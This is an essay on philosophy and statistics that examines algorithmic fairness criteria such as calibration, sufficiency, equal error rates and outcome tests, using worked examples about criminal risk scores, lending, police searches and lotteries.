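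They argue that this is wrong unless something outweighs it, because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. For example, an emergency doctor should use statistics about other patients if that improves the chance of saving a life, and a decision-maker may rely on statistics when individual evidence is missing or too costly. But once a practice needs a justification, good overall results may not be enough. The harm from mistakes might also have to be proportionate across groups, and a criterion such as equal error rates might make it so, which a case about coins can't rule out.

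They also consider the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's objection that individual evidence relies on generalisations too. They answer that one can generalise from a person's own past without looking at anyone else. This answer is hard to apply to the insurer, who needs to know how well past accidents predict future ones and presumably learned that from many drivers.

A second version of Hedden's example gives a stronger answer. Defendants are sent to the two rooms at random, and a calibrated algorithm of any kind predicts whether they will reoffend. It can use any features, including ones that reflect past injustice, and may have learned from thousands of other people. Its p and error rates can still differ between the rooms, but it isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. So even predictions based on other people's data don't need equal rates across arbitrary groups.

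Race and sex obviously differ from rooms in some ways, and Hedden notes that race is a basis of historical oppression and affects the features that an algorithm uses. But the claim to be treated as an individual doesn't explain why equal rates should matter for races and not for rooms, since a defendant in room B has that claim too. Even if Viganò and colleagues are right, they suggest separation as the criterion, so their reply gives little support to sufficiency.

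### What a score means for one person

A more recent challenge concerns calibration itself. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration by group doesn't ensure that scores mean the same thing for different people, because everyone belongs to many groups. Hu imagines an algorithm that gives a score of 8 to people in eight equally large groups, whose members have the outcome at these rates:

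| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Among people who score 8, the rate is 80% for black people, for white people and for each age, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. For Emily, a white woman aged 20, a score of 8 means a risk of 80% based on her race, 67.5% based on her sex, and 70% based on her race, sex and age together. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes with different rates, and the rates alone don't settle which class to use. According to Hu, people who say that calibration by race makes scores mean the same thing assume, without argument, that race is the right class for everyone.

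In the table, a judge who knows only the score should expect the same rate for black and white defendants. But a judge who also knows that the defendant is a man should expect a rate of 90% if he is black and 95% if he is white. For women, the rates are 70% if she is black and 65% if she is white. Calibration by race therefore removes the incentive to look at race only if the judge has no information besides the score.

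Multicalibration would help, but Hu argues that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group, since one can always define a group made up of the people the algorithm gets wrong. This argument has limited force because nobody can recognise the members of that group in advance. The best possible score is calibrated in every group that can be identified from the available information, and a judge who knows nothing more can take it at face value. Hu replies that limited information only forces the judge to use a particular class and doesn't make it the right one. This seems too demanding a standard of fairness for judges, who can act only on what they know, but it is a reasonable objection to an algorithm that doesn't use available information.

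A defender of calibration might claim instead that it protects women as a group, or the average woman, from biased scores. Hu calls this "cold comfort" to the individuals being scored, and makes this point against the philosopher Benjamin Eva, who thinks that fairness between groups doesn't require calibration. In Eva's example, an insurer gives drivers a risk score of 5% if they have good credit and 10% if they have bad credit. The outcome actually occurs for 3.75% of young drivers whatever their credit, 2.5% of older drivers with good credit, and 5% of older drivers with bad credit. Both scores are therefore miscalibrated by age. But if the four groups are equally large, older drivers are treated too harshly relative to young drivers at one score and too leniently at the other, and Eva concludes that the algorithm favours neither age group.

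An older driver with good credit is still scored as if they were no safer than a young one, and the favorable scores that older drivers with bad credit get don't help them. Hu also finds the score unfair to the young, because a young driver with bad credit gets twice the score of one with good credit although their risks are equal. Both complaints are about individuals, and neither requires choosing a criterion for groups.

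### Belief and action

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman questions whether equal predictive values have anything to do with fairness. She argues that they concern belief. If a high-risk label has the same predictive value for black and white defendants, a judge knows how much confidence to place in it. But fairness usually concerns how we treat people, and knowing what to believe doesn't settle how to treat them.

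Hellman proposes looking at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In the COMPAS data, this ratio is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the mistakes lean towards severity for black defendants and leniency for white defendants. Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool adds to an earlier injustice, not as unfair in themselves. This caution is justified, because in Hedden's example the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, and nothing is wrong. Hellman's preferred remedy is greater accuracy, which may mean letting an algorithm use race to decide which other facts matter. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white people than for black people. Hellman argues that American law is less of an obstacle to this than many designers assume.

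But belief and action are hard to separate when people act on the scores they receive. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, describe a service that tells Ann and Bob how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film they enjoy is worth 1 to them, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If they have a probability p of enjoying a film, watching it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch whenever p is above 0.5. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, someone who knows p for each film gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation.

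Only the women's scores are correct, but Bob doesn't know this. He watches some films he will probably dislike and misses others he would have enjoyed. Loi and Heitz follow the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen in defining unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which roughly means treating someone worse because they belong to a socially salient group, through a kind of act that leaves the group worse off when it is common. Bob's case fits this definition. Equal error rates wouldn't protect him either. If men's mistaken choices are films they had a 10% chance of enjoying, each carries an expected loss of 0.8, while a woman's mistake at 40% carries an expected loss of only 0.2.

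The example supports accurate scores more than it supports calibration. Loi and Heitz assume that Ann's score is the true probability for every film, which is a much stronger condition than calibration. If the service gave Bob a score of 0.5 for every film and he enjoyed half of them, his scores would be calibrated too, but he would gain nothing from them, while Ann would gain 0.25 each time. Men would still be worse off because of their sex, even though the scores were calibrated for both groups.

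Loi and Heitz's other example supports the opposite conclusion. A judge decides on parole using a high-risk label that has equal error rates for men and women. Men and women reoffend at different rates, so the label can't also satisfy sufficiency. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each person kept in prison who would not have reoffended, and none for anyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, the same share of men and women stay in prison, so they conclude that neither sex is worse off and that the judge doesn't discriminate.

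This step works only if the comparison is limited to people who would not reoffend. Suppose 50% of the men and 30% of the women would reoffend, and 20% of the others of each sex are kept in prison. The harm then falls on 10% of all men and 14% of all women. Loi and Heitz therefore need the further premise that people who would reoffend don't belong in the comparison. Many people would accept this premise, but it is a moral one, and the conclusion depends mostly on it. Their broader claim still holds that the same criterion can protect people in one use of a score and be irrelevant in another.

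### When the decision is a message

Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, describe a case where sufficiency seems right. A rental company warns some customers that a Ferrari would be dangerous for them to drive. Customers who receive the warning can rightly expect a higher risk of injury than those who don't, and this affects what they can complain about if they rent the car anyway. If 10% of the warned women but only 3% of the warned men were injured, the same warning would have meant a higher risk for women than for men. Apart from cases like this, Hertweck and Heitz find it unclear why sufficiency would matter morally.

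In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) explain what one must assume to apply sufficiency more widely. They treat each fairness criterion as a rule for distributing benefits, which depends on how one measures benefit and who has an equal claim to it. Everyone has an equal claim under independence, people with the same outcome do under separation, and people who received the same decision do under sufficiency. Sufficiency therefore requires that, among people who received the same decision, the average benefit be equal across groups, and that benefit depends on how things turn out for them.

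Sufficiency compares people only with others who received the same decision. This is reasonable for a warning, because the warning changes what a driver can expect, but strange for a loan. An applicant who complains about a refusal is asking why they were refused at all, and comparing them only with other refused applicants takes that refusal for granted. This is also why deciding by group alone can pass the test.

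### The outcome test

Economists have another reason to look at p. Gary Becker argued that a lender who demands more of women than of men will lend only to exceptionally safe women, and those women will repay more often than the men. A higher repayment rate among female borrowers is then a sign of a double standard. This is the *outcome test*. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) explains that researchers who compare loan rates have to adjust for everything relevant that the bank knew about its applicants, and they rarely have all of that information. Becker's test needs only the results. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) lists applications of the test to policing, lending and scientific publication.

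The outcome test checks whether p is equal across groups, which is half of sufficiency. It treats unequal p as evidence of unequal cutoffs, without assuming that unequal p is unfair in itself. The evidence is weak because of infra-marginality, which means that p is an average over everyone the bank accepts from a group, while a double standard shows in the least promising person it accepts.

Police searches can illustrate both ways the test goes wrong. Officers stop drivers whose chances of carrying contraband vary, and p is the share of searches that find it.

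| Officers search drivers with | Searched in group a | p in group a | Searched in group b | p in group b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at least a 10% chance, in both groups | 100 at 10%, 100 at 50% | 30% | 100 at 10%, 20 at 50% | 17% |
| at least a 10% chance in group a, 5% in group b | 100 at 10%, 100 at 50% | 30% | 80 at 5%, 100 at 50% | 30% |

In the first row, the officers apply one standard to everyone, but the outcome test suggests that they search group b on weaker evidence. In the second row, they do search group b on weaker evidence, but the test does not detect it.

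Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a threshold test, which estimates officers' cutoffs and the distribution of risk in each group at the same time. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice. A drawback of the threshold test is that it has to estimate risks that nobody observes directly.

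Comparing selection rates as well as repayment rates can help detect a stricter cutoff for one group. A stricter cutoff lowers the share of the group's applicants who get loans and raises the repayment rate among its borrowers, so finding both is more suspicious than finding either alone. It still isn't proof, because both can occur when the cutoff is the same for everyone. Suppose one group has 100 applicants with an 80% chance of repaying and 900 with a 20% chance, and another has 300 at 80%, 300 at 50% and 400 at 20%. A bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance makes 100 loans in the first group and 600 in the second, and the repayment rates are 80% and 65%.

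Even a perfect test for double standards would be narrow. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they define bias as a departure from maximum profit. Becker's lender does wrong by turning away profitable customers, so a lender that turns none of them away passes, however its decisions affect the people it refuses. Kasy proposes studying how automated decisions change people's welfare, between groups and within them.

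### Equal treatment and lotteries

If a bank lends to everyone, and 50% of borrowers repay in group a and 30% in group b, the outcome test suggests that the bank is harder on group a, even though it applies no standard to either group. Lending to everyone fails sufficiency in this case, and so does a lottery for loans, yet neither rule looks obviously unfair.

Perhaps sufficiency is meant only for predictions, and these rules allocate something without predicting anything. Brighton and Hove, in England, caused a public outcry when it used a lottery to assign school places. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) defends such lotteries for people with equal claims, because they give each person an equal chance when equal shares are impossible and keep out unjust influences. If 50% of the winners from one neighbourhood later pass their exams and 30% of those from another do, the difference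 is no objection to the lottery, because the offer of a place does not predict exam results.

This explains why the test seems misplaced for a school lottery, but the distinction between predictions and allocations doesn't separate the cases where fairness requires sufficiency from those where it doesn't. Hedden's algorithm only makes yes-or-no predictions, and these are fair but fail sufficiency. Sufficiency can also matter for an allocation. If a bank reports its refusals to other lenders, they may treat a refusal as evidence about the applicant, and then it matters whether it is equally good evidence in each group. The requirement seems to depend on whether people will rely on a score or decision as a guide to the outcome without looking further.

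These rules may be unfair because they treat unlike cases alike, but that wouldn't show that the test is right, because sufficiency doesn't measure that kind of unfairness. A bank that lends on the same terms to someone with a 90% chance of repaying and someone with a 10% chance ignores a difference that matters. If the groups' base rates were equal, the bank would pass the test while ignoring the same differences between individuals. A single cutoff on accurate scores responds to those differences but usually fails the test.

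The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness makes this more precise. A claim, in his sense, is a reason for a good to go to a person because it is owed to them, and fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his conclusion that people with equal claims have been treated with perfect fairness if they all get the same amount, even if that is nothing. Any reason to satisfy the claims has to come from something other than fairness. If loan applicants have equal claims, a bank that lends to everyone and a bank that lends to no one are both perfectly fair on this theory, and both fail sufficiency when base rates differ.

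When a good can't be divided and the claims are unequal, Broome recommends a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of their claim. Nathaniel Sharadin defends this proposal in *Utilitas* against critics who call it unacceptable. Suppose that a better credit risk had a stronger claim to a loan, which Broome doesn't say, and that a bank gave each applicant a chance of a loan equal to their chance of repaying it.

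| Chance of repaying, and of a loan | Applicants in group a | Applicants in group b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 300 | 100 |
| 50% | 300 | 300 |
| 20% | 400 | 600 |
| **Result** | | |
| Loans | 470 | 350 |
| Borrowers who repay, p | 283/470 = 60% | 163/350 = 47% |
| Refused who would repay, q | 187/530 = 35% | 187/650 = 29% |

The weighted lottery treats people differently in exact proportion to the difference in their chances of repaying, so it treats everyone with the same chance the same way. It fails for both p and q.

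The remaining answer, that fairness doesn't require sufficiency, at least not for decisions, fits these cases best. A defender of sufficiency could reply that lending to everyone does more damage in group b, where 70% of borrowers default instead of 50%. That may be a serious objection to the policy, but it depends on how much default harms borrowers. Sufficiency would fail by the same 20 points if default were harmless, or if the bank lent to nobody and nobody defaulted.

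One can accept all this and still think that lending by lottery is a bad idea. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asks when fairness requires a random choice among candidates for a scarce good, and argues that a utilitarian approach can't answer this adequately. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) considers a case where one can save either five people or one. He holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose, but that one should save the five because the greater good overrides fairness. Similarly, a bank may have good reasons not to draw lots even if the draw would be fair.

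The case for sufficiency is stronger for scores than for decisions, though it depends on how people use the scores. If a score is too high for one group and too low for another, judges, patients or customers who take it at face value will misjudge people in ways that depend on their group. Correcting the score gives a more accurate estimate, and one can explain that benefit to the person concerned. Some of the ways of making decisions pass the test are much harder to explain to the person they affect.

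### What to tell the person who loses the draw

Some repairs for a cutoff select people at random. In one, the bank equalises p and q by lending to three in seven of the people in group a who have a 50% chance of repaying, and to one in seven of those in group b.

The usual defence of lotteries doesn't cover this one. For Saunders, a lottery is fair because it gives equal chances to people with equal claims. Here, two applicants have the same chance of repaying, but one is three times as likely to get a loan because of their group. The bank also isn't short of money to lend. Someone who loses a draw for a school place can be told that another child with an equal claim got it, but when an applicant loses this draw, nobody gets the loan in their place. The bank makes about 570 loans instead of 1,000, and every applicant who gets one would have got it without the lottery.

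Philosophers call this levelling down, and Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues note that it is a standing objection to criteria that demand equality between groups. The bank could reply that these applicants lose little. If a default hurts a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps, a loan with a 50% chance of repayment is worth nothing to the borrower on average, so an applicant who is refused one loses nothing on average. That would answer a complaint about harm, but it gives no reason for the unequal odds. It also fails for any applicant who would gain more by repaying the loan than they would lose by defaulting.

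Another repair is for the bank to keep its cutoff and make 120 extra loans, by lottery, to people in group a who have a 20% chance of repaying. No one loses a loan, but 600 people in group b with the same chance of repaying get none, even though group b has the lower base rate. The bank can't tell them that the people it chose needed the money more or were more likely to repay. And 96 of the 120 new borrowers will default, so it isn't clear that the loans help them.

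The bank might reply that the group gains, because the bank's decisions are now equally informative about both groups. Hu finds this kind of assurance empty, because the person harmed isn't the one who benefits. An appeal to past injustice doesn't help either. If discrimination has lowered the repayment rate in a disadvantaged group, that might justify a more lenient cutoff for its members. But making p equal often requires a stricter cutoff, as it did for black applicants in the experiment with FICO scores.

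The case for randomising is strongest when the decision has to be a single word that people rely on, such as a warning. Even then, the rental company would do better to tell each customer their estimated risk. If the score is calibrated, it already means the same thing in both groups without randomising. If the concern is inequality between the groups, Hedden suggests changing the background conditions or the way people use the predictions instead. A city that worries about the effect of a congestion charge on poor drivers can keep the charge and cut taxes for people with low incomes. A bank can't set tax policy, but it can offer smaller loans or better terms to applicants near the cutoff, and make the same offer to everyone with the same chance of repaying.
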